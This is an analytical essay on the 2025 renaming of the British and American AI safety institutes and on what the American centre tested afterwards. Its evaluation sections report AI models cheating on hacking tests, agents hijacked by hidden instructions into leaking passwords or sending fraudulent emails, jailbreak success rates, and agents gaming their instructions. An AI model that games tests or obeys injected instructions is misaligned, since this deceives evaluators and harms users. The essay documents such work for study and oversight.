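In both countries, the reference to security did more than either adjective to exclude everyday harms. The British institute's career advice experiment found an effect that was demonstrable by any ordinary standard, and other researchers could repeat the experiment. But unequal career advice falls outside the American remit because it does not threaten national security.

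The adjectives matter more for severe risks that nobody has yet shown to be real. Suppose researchers expect future models to be able to copy themselves onto outside computers and resist deletion, but no existing model can. Under the British wording, the institute could work on this immediately, because the harm could be great and has obvious security implications. Kyle's letter to Parliament supports that reading, since it included risks whose full extent the government did not yet know.

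Whether self-copying falls within the American centre's focus depends on what "demonstrable" means, which the department did not define. If it means that someone has already demonstrated the risk, self-copying is excluded until a model does it. If it means that the risk can be demonstrated in principle, self-copying is included as soon as someone can design a test for it. The second meaning fits the rest of the text better, because Lutnick's department asked for tests of capabilities that "may" pose risks and gave biosecurity as an example. The evidence on biology that the two governments had published by then came from question sets and laboratory-style tasks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored well below human experts on most of them. If such evidence was enough for biosecurity, the department can hardly have wanted proof of actual harm.

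Even on this generous reading, the American wording is narrower. Tests of today's models cannot demonstrate a danger that will appear only in much more capable ones, or one that a model conceals during testing. The British institute has clear grounds to prepare for such dangers, but the American centre would have to stretch its remit to do so.

The Commerce Department's word, "demonstrable", has the advantage that testers must say what would count as evidence of a risk, which lets other people check the result. The British word, "serious", carries no such requirement, so a minister could give money and staff to a frightening but far-fetched scenario, or dismiss a well-documented harm as not serious enough. The American wording is therefore better for keeping speculation out of a technical agency, although the British wording is better suited to preparing for disasters without precedent.

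The British and American positions differ most clearly on loss of control. Kyle had raised it in Munich and in Parliament, but Lutnick's department did not mention it. The closest item in the June statement is the search for covert behaviour in adversaries' systems, which mainly concerns what a foreign developer might have planted. The July plan did support research on control, but presented poor control mainly as an obstacle to using AI in defence. Staff at the American centre who wanted to test for loss of control in 2025 would have had to argue that the words "such as" covered it, or rely on Biden's memorandum, which Trump had put under review in January.

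## Why both governments changed course

Peter Kyle and Howard Lutnick announced the new remits and gave brief public reasons for them. Commentators soon suggested others. The main explanations are domestic politics, British alignment with Washington, the institutes' need to survive, growing AI capabilities in hacking and biology, and the secret knowledge that only governments hold. Competition with China also played a part. Domestic politics accounts for most of the American change. The British change is harder to explain, because the institute already worked mainly on security and several pressures on the government built up within a few weeks.

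### The reasons officials gave

In a video report by Brooksl, Kyle said he was renaming the institute to be "honest with the public" about its work. Since taking office about seven months earlier, he had seen its staff examine new models for chemical, biological and radiological dangers. In Munich he added that the change matched what most people would expect of such an institute, though he gave no evidence for this. He also pointed to a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security.

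Kyle may plausibly have renamed the institute to describe its work more accurately, since most of its published tests concerned security. But that does not explain why he also ruled out work on bias, or why he waited until February 2025. Three months earlier, he was still planning a law to make the institute's "safety" remit permanent.

In the five weeks before he spoke in Munich, his government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful new model, and world leaders met in Paris to discuss AI. The timing supports explanations that involve one of these events over those based on slower causes, such as an 18-month trend, but it doesn't show which event mattered most.

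The timing of the American change is easier to explain, because Lutnick announced the new remit less than five months after Trump took office. He complained that censorship and regulation had held back innovators and, unlike Kyle, cited no trend in what models could do.

### "Censorship" in America and growth in Britain

In Paris that February, American Vice President JD Vance had clarified what the administration meant by censorship. According to Hallam's *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), Vance complained about the costs of the European Union's privacy law and its Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. He accepted protecting children from online predators but objected to a government keeping adults from opinions it considers misinformation.

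On this view, even voluntary government work on misinformation is suspect because officials must decide what is false. This would explain why the Commerce Department dropped synthetic content and individual rights from the centre's remit but kept the tests for weapons and hacking, which the administration had not attacked. It would also explain the centre's new duty to oppose foreign regulation, which has no obvious connection to better evidence about biology or cyber attacks.

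Carvao (2025) argued that the renaming was a shift from long-term risk mitigation and public accountability to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". That fairly describes Lutnick's language but understates how much of the security testing he kept.

In Britain, the domestic explanation is economic growth. Kyle linked the renaming to the Plan for Change, the Labour government's list of objectives for the parliament, and to the government's hopes of building a large AI industry. He argued that companies will adopt AI only if they trust it, so work on security helps growth. He also told his audience in Munich that the institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access".

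But that argument supports tests for bias too. A bank may avoid a model that criminals can misuse, but it may also avoid one that treats customers unfairly. Canada's government used a similar argument for an institute that kept the word "safety" in its name. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) suggested that the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, tell Parliament that ensuring safety was critical to building public trust.

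A government that cared only about growth might also have chosen a quite different body. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wanted Britain to set up an "AI Solutions Institute" to spread good practice in using the technology. Bhatti thought this would do more for AI progress than "doubling down" on narrow risks. The growth programme helps explain why Kyle wanted a name that sounded less wary of AI, but not why he chose "security".

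### The Paris summit and alignment with Washington

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Its closing declaration called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical, safe and sustainable, among other things. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, 61 countries and regional blocs, including China, signed the declaration. The United States and Britain refused to sign it.

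The American government did not formally give its reasons for refusing to sign the declaration, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reported that the administration disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The British government told reporters that it agreed with much of the text. It objected that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

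CSIS concluded that the two countries had refused for "very different reasons". Their own explanations support this, since Britain said it wanted more about security, while Vance mostly warned against regulation. However, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was difficult to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with.

Kyle renamed the institute three days after the summit. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* treated the refusal to sign as the first indication of the new British strategy. Meyer wrote in Fortune that Britain appeared to be "falling into lockstep" with Trump. The day before the announcement, Axios (2025) reported the planned change alongside Vance's remark in Paris that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety".

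Downing Street denied following the Americans in refusing to sign the AI declaration. A spokesperson told the BBC, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". According to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*, the prime minister's spokesperson was "not aware of the US reasons or position", and a government source rejected the suggestion that Britain was trying to curry favour. These denials were not about the institute, and they carry limited weight because a government trying to please Washington would be unlikely to admit it.

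Britain had practical reasons to avoid a quarrel with the United States. Trump had just announced tariffs on steel and aluminium that would affect British exporters, and the BBC reported that Britain was not expected to retaliate immediately. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed Britain's refusal to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, partly because it kept open "opportunities to work closely with our US partners".

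The best evidence that Britain was aligning its policy with America's is Kyle's promise that the institute would not look into freedom of speech. Free speech had never been one of the institute's main subjects, but it was one of Vance's main complaints in Paris that same week. Kyle may have wanted to reassure the American government that British testers would not police opinions. But he may have had a domestic audience in mind, because British politicians also argue about online speech.

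Other parts of Kyle's speech fit less well with the idea that Britain was aligning itself with Washington. He called losing control of advanced AI "catastrophic" three days after Vance had dismissed talk of safety, and he insisted on testing models from every country, including America. He also could not have copied the American remit, because Lutnick did not announce it until June. He may have guessed what was coming, since CSIS noted widespread rumours in Paris that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name too. If Washington influenced the British institute, it most likely affected the new name and the excluded subjects, not the main programme of tests.

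Britain's focus on security did not guarantee American cooperation, even if the government had hoped it would. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The request is weak evidence about Kyle's motives, because it came 19 months after the shift, when Andy Burnham was prime minister. But it suggests that the two governments' priorities still differed.

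### DeepSeek and competition with China

In January 2025, DeepSeek made a new reasoning model freely available. Hallam reported that shares in Nvidia, the American company whose chips most developers use, fell 17 per cent. In Paris, Vance compared cheap AI from authoritarian countries to the subsidised cameras and telecoms equipment they had exported. He warned that adopting it meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to infiltrate that nation's information systems.

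The instructions on foreign AI in Lutnick's remit reflected the same reasoning. Models' growing ability to assist with cyber attacks would have justified testing every powerful model, but not singling out adversaries or measuring market adoption. Rivalry with China therefore explains these new tasks better than evidence of growing capabilities does.

Competition with China also had some influence in Britain. In Munich, Kyle cited DeepSeek and said that success would depend on the democratic world "rallying together to maintain our leadership in AI". In the interview with Brooks, he described Britain's testing as work "that no other country can do". Britain could offer the Americans useful security testing, so competition with China and alignment with Washington may both have pushed Kyle toward national security.

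But competition with China does not explain why he excluded bias. The institute could have tested a Chinese model for political or social bias as easily as for knowledge of weapons, and the White House later gave the American centre a similar task.

### Survival under a new name

The American centre was in danger in early 2025. Its founding order had been revoked, its first director had left, and the new administration disliked the word "safety" in its name. According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the centre's core mission had continued under a new name because lawmakers of both parties, industry groups and the public supported it. The group added that NIST had begun its work on frontier AI under the first Trump administration, and that Trump's latest budget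 proposal kept funding for AI research.

The group campaigns for more government work on AI risks, so it had reason to present the change as a success. But the centre's remit supports much of the group's account, since the three main testing subjects were the same as under Biden. Officials and members of Congress could defend security work without sounding as if they were defending a Democratic project.

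The need to avoid closure explains why the centre still existed in June better than it explains why its remit changed, because Lutnick, who wrote the new terms, was one of the people who could have closed it. Staff or outside supporters would have influenced the change if they had persuaded him by presenting the centre's work as a matter of security, but neither Lutnick nor Carson described such an effort.

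The British institute faced much less political danger than the American one. Labour had kept the institute that a Conservative government founded, and Kyle boasted in Munich that Britain had built the largest government team dedicated to understanding AI's capabilities and risks. A name that appealed to both parties might protect the institute from a future government, but this is speculation, and nothing in early 2025 forced Kyle to seek that protection.

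### Work that only governments can do

The American and British governments had argued since 2023 that only states hold the secret knowledge needed to test models for some dangers. It would make sense for a state body to concentrate on those dangers and leave the rest to universities, charities and regulators. Kyle's plans for the institute to work with defence scientists and the national cyber agency fit this idea, as does his letter to Parliament, in which he said other parts of his department were dealing with bias.

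However, the argument was just as good in November 2023, when the institute's founders included societal impacts in its remit, so it doesn't explain the change in 2025. Dividing the work also requires someone else to take over the rest, and the grant competition Kyle cited as addressing bias was almost over.

Secret knowledge is a good reason for the two bodies to work with intelligence agencies, but it explains only part of their new priorities. Banks and charities also know a great deal about fraud, for example, and the American centre was to lead unclassified evaluations.

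AI Now suspected that the British government had another purpose, which was to use frontier AI in defence and national security. It inferred this from the British institute's partnership with the defence science laboratory. Kyle had announced only that the partners would assess the models' scientific capabilities, so AI Now was going beyond the evidence. The inference fits American policy better, since the White House wanted research on controlling AI largely so that the armed forces could rely on the technology.

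### Did rising capabilities move other countries too?

The trend Kyle cited gave him good reason to do more security testing but not to stop testing for bias, since models' improvement at chemistry had not made bias less common. The trend also does not explain why the two countries treated autonomy differently. Kyle warned that "novel risks" would come from AI agents acting with little human instruction, but a few months later the Commerce Department left autonomy out of the centre's remit. If the same evidence had determined both remits, they should have treated autonomy more similarly.

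Much of the evidence was public, including the International AI Safety Report, published shortly before the Paris summit. Yet the institutes of Japan, Singapore, Canada and South Korea all kept their names, which suggests that the public evidence alone was not enough to make governments turn their safety institutes into security institutes.

Japan also kept a broad remit. In its July 2026 presentation, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) listed its scope as social impact, governance, AI systems, content and data. It had a security team, and the 12 ministries and agencies involved included the defence ministry and police, but also the ministries for health, education and farming.

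Japan responded to stronger models with more staff and new cybersecurity measures, without removing social harms from its institute's work. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, the government decided in its AI Basic Plan of December 2025 to roughly double the institute's staff immediately, using the size of the British institute as a benchmark. The plan also recognised attacks that use AI as a new cybersecurity problem. In May 2026, prime minister Sanae Takaichi ordered quick action on cybersecurity because of fears that attackers might use Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model. Jiji Press' *Japan’s Takaichi Urges Govt to Take Cybersecurity Measures* (2026) described plans to protect critical infrastructure and to find and fix weaknesses in computer systems.

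Singapore's institute is even further from the British model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* lists "societal impact studies" as a key focus, with emotional dependency and cognitive offloading (leaving one's thinking to a machine) as examples. The institute also tests whether models work fairly across languages and cultures, partly to reduce biased output. It has worked with its South Korean counterpart to test whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks.

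The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's main risks include impersonation and fraud using synthetic content, as well as systems that may be dangerous or hinder human oversight. The British institute also works on fraud, while the American centre's June remit does not include human oversight. Canada moved somewhat closer to the British vocabulary in October 2026, although its institute was still called a safety institute. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) described cooperation on "AI security", including the exchange of sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

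South Korea's case is less clear. The text of its AI Basic Act from the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026) has an article titled "AI Safety Institute", so a minister probably could not have changed the name on their own, as Kyle did. The Korea AI Safety Institute's *Organization* lists responding to national security risks as one of several tasks of the policy section, while other staff work on evaluation and basic research. The name was still in use when the Japanese and South Korean institutes held their first joint technical workshop in October 2026, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合*.

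That October, the institute's head, Kim Myuhng-joo, said the leading institutes were moving from hypothetical threats towards malicious use (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*). This gives the capability explanation some support, but the shift could equally reflect the influence of Britain and America, whose institutes were among the leaders Kim had in mind.

The European Union and India are less useful comparisons. The EU AI Office never had "safety" in its name, and much of its work comes from the EU's AI Act, which officials cannot change by announcement. India announced its AI Safety Institute only at the end of January 2025, about two weeks before Kyle dropped "safety" from the British institute's name.

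The comparison with other countries is limited because Britain and America had earlier access to unreleased models and more experience testing them, so their governments may have seen dangers that others had not. Some smaller institutes may also have left the most sensitive tests to the British and American ones. Even so, the other countries' choices make it unlikely that evidence of what the models could do was the only cause of the change. A government could respond to that evidence by adding security work, but would need another reason to drop other subjects.

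### The international network drops "safety"

The institutes did agree on one shared name change. On 21 November 2024, ten members, including the European Commission, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. In their mission statement, they promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In early December 2025, the members met in San Diego and confirmed a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

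The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, attributed the change to the network's evolving priorities and the need for the science of testing to keep pace with AI. This explanation does not mention American objections to the word "safety". Britain became the network's coordinator at the time of the change.

The head of South Korea's institute said that the members had changed the network's name after "UK-led calls" to move away from the old label, and that the main purpose was to adjust the network's priorities to rapid changes in AI (Yoo, 2025, *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says*). Kyle's choice of words in February had therefore become part of British diplomacy by the end of the year, although Lutnick had also dropped "safety" in June.

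The members chose a name about measurement instead of replacing "safety" with "security", as they might have done if they had all concluded that hacking and weapons were now the main concern. The name suited the American centre, which belongs to a measurement agency, and did not commit Japan or Singapore to narrowing their own work. At a later meeting in Seoul, the members continued to work on the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. They could cooperate on this subject without agreeing which risks came first.

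## What the American centre tested after the change

Between June 2025 and November 2026, the American centre published six evaluations of Chinese models and no full evaluation of an American one. It also studied how attackers can take over AI agents and helped the company Scale AI build a chemistry test. Hacking was the danger it measured most often. Biology and chemistry, the other two examples of "demonstrable" risk in the June remit, took up much less of its published work.

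### How an evaluation runs

The White House's AI Action Plan told the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives this instruction as the reason for the first evaluation. The centre's own priorities were consistent with this. In March 2026 its chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five focus areas, which appear in slides from NIST (2026) and do not include hacking, biology or chemistry: the spread of AI through the American economy, support for American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and the protection of American AI from adversaries.

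Within these limits, the centre mostly tested whichever new Chinese model was strongest. It described four of the six as the best Chinese model or the best open-weight model it had seen. (Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it.)

The best-documented case is GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. According to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from a public website and ran the model on the centre's own cloud servers, so they did not depend on Z.ai for access. NIST warned that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results. Staff accessed the American comparison models through cloud services, and for the capability tests they used non-public versions without the usual filters.

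Staff first repeated two of Z.ai's published tests to check that they had set the model up correctly. They then measured its ability in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics. They also tested how easily an attacker could hijack the model when it worked as an agent, and whether it refused harmful requests.

The centre also checks whether models cheat on its tests. In December 2025, two of its researchers, Hamin and Edelman, described how staff had used an AI tool to search the records of past tests. Some models had looked up the answers online, and others had crashed a target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. Models succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3 per cent of the records for one set of hacking challenges and 4.8 per cent for another. These rates are small compared with the gaps between models that the centre later reported, some of which exceeded 20 percentage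 points.

The centre combined the results using item response theory, a method borrowed from the study of human exams. Each model has an unknown ability θ and each task an unknown difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore has an even chance of solving it. The centre finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of successes and failures, then converts θ into points, with a 400-point lead meaning ten times the odds of success. It can then look for an American model with the same score as the model being evaluated and see how much older the American model is.

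GLM-5.2's overall score was level with that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. But using a single score means assuming that a model's abilities rise together, and GLM-5.2's did not. It solved 98.6 per cent of one set of school mathematics problems, compared with 99.5 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, it scored 21 per cent, compared with Mythos Preview's 57. The centre also calculated a separate score for hacking, which is more useful to a security agency than the overall score.

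The centre finished this assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July, according to NIST (2026), so the public and companies deciding whether to use the model received the result at the same time. Government buyers are another audience. NIST's list of news about the centre includes an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, to help evaluate AI at the buying stage.

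In 2024 the centre published reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which it had tested before their release. It published nothing similar after June 2025, so its public results for American models are now mainly comparisons for Chinese ones.

### DeepSeek, September 2025

The centre published its first evaluation under the new remit on 30 September 2025. Staff compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. They used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including public ones and others the centre had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

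The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from December 2025, lists the percentage of tasks solved on eight benchmarks by most of these models and by a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

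| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 89.3 |
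| MMMLU (knowledge) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 | 83.8 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek did worst on security. In a simulated workplace, attackers hid instructions in the material an agent had to read. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the American frontier models. Some sent fraudulent emails or gave away the user's passwords. The centre did not give the rates behind this figure, which could mean 12 per cent against 1 or 60 per cent against 5. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent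 for the American models.

The centre also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, and that downloads of DeepSeek models from model-sharing sites had grown by nearly 1,000 per cent since January 2025. Lutnick concluded from these findings that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

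### Were the comparisons fair?

A hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own servers can download DeepSeek, whose weights are public, but not GPT-5 or Opus 4. For that buyer, the relevant American rival is gpt-oss, the only open-weight model among the four American models tested. DeepSeek's V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the table and lost on the two hacking tests. The claim that DeepSeek lags behind American models is therefore true of the best models from each country but misleading for someone choosing between the open ones.

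Comparing DeepSeek's models with the strongest American ones still makes sense for judging which country leads, which was one of the questions in the centre's remit. The comparison is much less relevant to whether DeepSeek's models are dangerous, since a model that is worse at hacking is, other things being equal, less useful to criminals.

The centre's finding that DeepSeek trailed on cost is weaker, because its evidence was that a single American model cost 35 per cent less on average to reach a similar level on 13 benchmarks. That cannot show that American models in general cost less. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5-mini. The security news site iHLS noted that the centre had matched models by performance and not by size, which is reasonable because buyers pay for results, whatever the model's size.

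The centre was more open about its method the next time. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on 1 May, explains that staff excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro or cost significantly more per unit of text, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent lower to 41 per cent higher. The publication of that result suggests that the centre did not choose its comparisons only to flatter American companies, although it had the same political leadership as in September.

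### Political bias under another name

The administration had objected to official work on bias and misinformation, but the centre was now assessing the politics of chatbots' answers. The June remit allowed this as work on "malign foreign influence", and the Action Plan required it for Chinese models.

The DeepSeek evaluation used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the centre used a larger set and reported the average percentage of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agreed with. Kimi K2 Thinking scored about 26 per cent in Chinese, roughly the same as DeepSeek's R1-0528, but only 7 per cent in English and very little in Spanish or Arabic. With different questions and talking points, the same method could test whether an American model favours an American party.

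One reasonable argument for treating the Chinese case differently is that a government that can order a company to censor its model might also order it to mislead foreigners, and users would have trouble finding out. But Kimi K2 Thinking's result of 7 per cent in English suggests that its censorship was aimed mostly at people writing in Chinese, which is fairly reassuring if the worry was influence over Americans.

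The centre then seems to have lost interest in measuring party narratives. Its published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 contain no such scores, and it did not explain why.

### Later Chinese models and hacking

From May 2026 the evaluations increasingly measured how far Chinese models trailed in hacking. DeepSeek had presented V4 Pro as about equal to American models released two months earlier, but the centre put the lag at about eight months. Staff had chosen the benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public, which made it harder for a developer to train for them, deliberately or by accident. V4 Pro scored 800 points against 1,260 for GPT-5.5, which gives GPT-5.5 about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. The two models were nearly level in mathematics, but GPT-5.5 solved 71 per cent of the hacking challenges and V4 Pro an estimated 32 per cent.

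GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models in hacking ability, where the centre judged it similar to Opus 4.6, a model about four months older. It was much harder to hijack than DeepSeek's earlier models. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against it, although it resisted attacks tailored to it by an automated system less well than the closed American models did. Weak security was evidently a fault of some Chinese models, not all of them.

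GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used a jailbreak. But it never refused to work on ten exploit-building tasks, which required similar skills but had no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. The biology results are little evidence of whether it could help someone make a weapon, because the centre graded whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether its answers were correct.

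In these safeguard tests, the American models had their usual filters, while GLM-5.2 had only the refusals that Z.ai had trained into it, as it would for anyone who downloaded it. A company hosting GLM-5.2 could add filters, but a criminal would not, and could even remove the trained refusals. The centre therefore described its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

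The British institute joined the next test, of Moonshot's Kimi K3. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the company released the model and four days before it planned to publish the weights. Testing this early limited the assessment, because the way Moonshot hosted the model allowed the two bodies to run only a selection of their hacking tests.

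Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24. GLM-5.2 had scored about 21 per cent in the centre's report two weeks earlier, so small differences on this test are not very meaningful. Kimi K3 did not gain full control over what the target software ran in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average.

In a second test, Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the most reliable American models completed it six or seven times. NIST concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty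 for setting off alarms, so a real company would be harder to attack.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and the centre published an assessment of its hacking ability on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that the centre found it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In their own tests, the researchers got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and gains from that contrast, but the centre had already found that two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, would help build attacks.

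These evaluations are a better argument for testing Chinese models than the DeepSeek report was. A model is dangerous, wherever it comes from, if anyone can download it, it can carry out a simple attack alone and it does not refuse to try. The American models in the same tests were even more capable, and the main protection against their misuse was filters that the centre had switched off to measure the models.

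### Securing AI agents

The centre's work on agents applied to both American and foreign models. It dealt mainly with hijacking through instructions hidden in emails, web pages or documents, the kind of attack the centre had tried on DeepSeek's models.

The largest body of evidence came from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and that every model was hijacked at least once. The centre analysed the results in early 2026 with Gray Swan, the British institute and several developers. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and the more capable ones were not always harder to hijack. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models usually worked on less resistant ones too, but the reverse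 was not true.

This finding qualifies the DeepSeek report. American models were harder to hijack than DeepSeek's, but none was secure against a large number of determined people. The finding also supports the centre's use of attacks tailored to each model, since a model that resists a fixed list of known attacks may still be vulnerable to a new one.

In January 2026 the centre published a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), asking companies and researchers how they secured their agents. The request also covers agents that "pursue misaligned objectives" or game their instructions by meeting the letter of a task while defeating its purpose, both of which can happen without an attacker. The June remit had left out system autonomy, but the request brought back a small part of it as a question of product security. The centre later published a report on the replies, and also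 started an initiative on standards for agents.

### DualChem

Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, on 28 October 2026, soon after the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The centre had signed the research agreement with Scale in February 2025, four months before Lutnick rewrote the centre's remit. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with. Chemical weapons were a priority for the centre under both Biden and Trump.

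DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests had mostly used openly harmful requests, which a developer can train a model to recognise. Scale instead wrote realistic questions whose answers could help make either a useful material or a dangerous one. It kept the questions private so that developers could not train models on them.

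Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models. The models were generally right about 50 per cent of the time, and the best reached about 67 per cent. Their assessments of how serious a question was often differed from the experts'. Even when models flagged a question as possibly dual-use, they usually answered it. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

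That is the most worrying result, because it suggests that teaching models to recognise a risky question is not enough to make them handle it carefully. The accuracy figures are harder to judge, because a wrong answer might stop a would-be poisoner or only delay one, and a model that gets half the answers right is not reassuring if those include the difficult steps. Scale wanted to know how much a model could help a novice, but measuring that would require an uplift study.

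On 24 November the centre asked for comments on draft guidance for measuring uplift, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The comment period runs until 22 February 2027.

### What the centre published, by subject

The centre's news page lists 16 items published between June 2025 and late November 2026. Five more are missing from it: the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, three articles on NIST's *CAISI Research Blog*, and the report on the replies about agents, which appears in a NIST list of publications. That makes 21 in all. DualChem is not counted because Scale published it.

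Seven of the 21 concern measurement methods, including the draft on uplift and work on topics such as the statistics of model tests, cheating and monitoring after release. Six evaluate Chinese models, and four cover agent security. Three announce cooperation with American developers, a non-profit and the federal purchasing agency. The remaining one advises on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI systems.

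Ten of the 21 publications deal with computer security, counting the work on agents and the six evaluations of Chinese models, which all include hacking. None of the 21 is mainly about biology or chemistry, although the evaluation of GLM-5.2 included a set of biology questions. None covers discrimination, emotional dependence or effects on jobs, and only two, both evaluations of Chinese models, cover political slant.

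Publication counts are a poor guide to how staff spent their time. The centre may have tested models for biological and chemical dangers and kept the results secret, since a detailed report of a model's answers about weapons could help someone make them. Secrecy is much less likely to explain the lack of published work on discrimination, because publishing those results would not help an attacker.

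## What the British institute worked on after the change

The British institute published more than the American centre, and on a wider range of risks. The AI Security Institute's blog index, *Updates on AISI's work*, has 72 entries from March 2025 to late October 2026. Hacking was a large part of this work, in keeping with the institute's new name. The institute also ran experiments on political persuasion, studied emotional dependence on chatbots, and wrote about loss of control more often than about any other risk. In November 2026 its directors publicly warned the prime minister about loss of control.

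### The research agenda

The AI Security Institute published its research agenda on 6 May 2025, less than three months after it was renamed. It named six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, human influence and societal resilience. Two more teams worked on measurement. One checked the statistics behind the tests, and the other tried to get the best possible performance out of each model so that the institute would not underestimate what the model could do.

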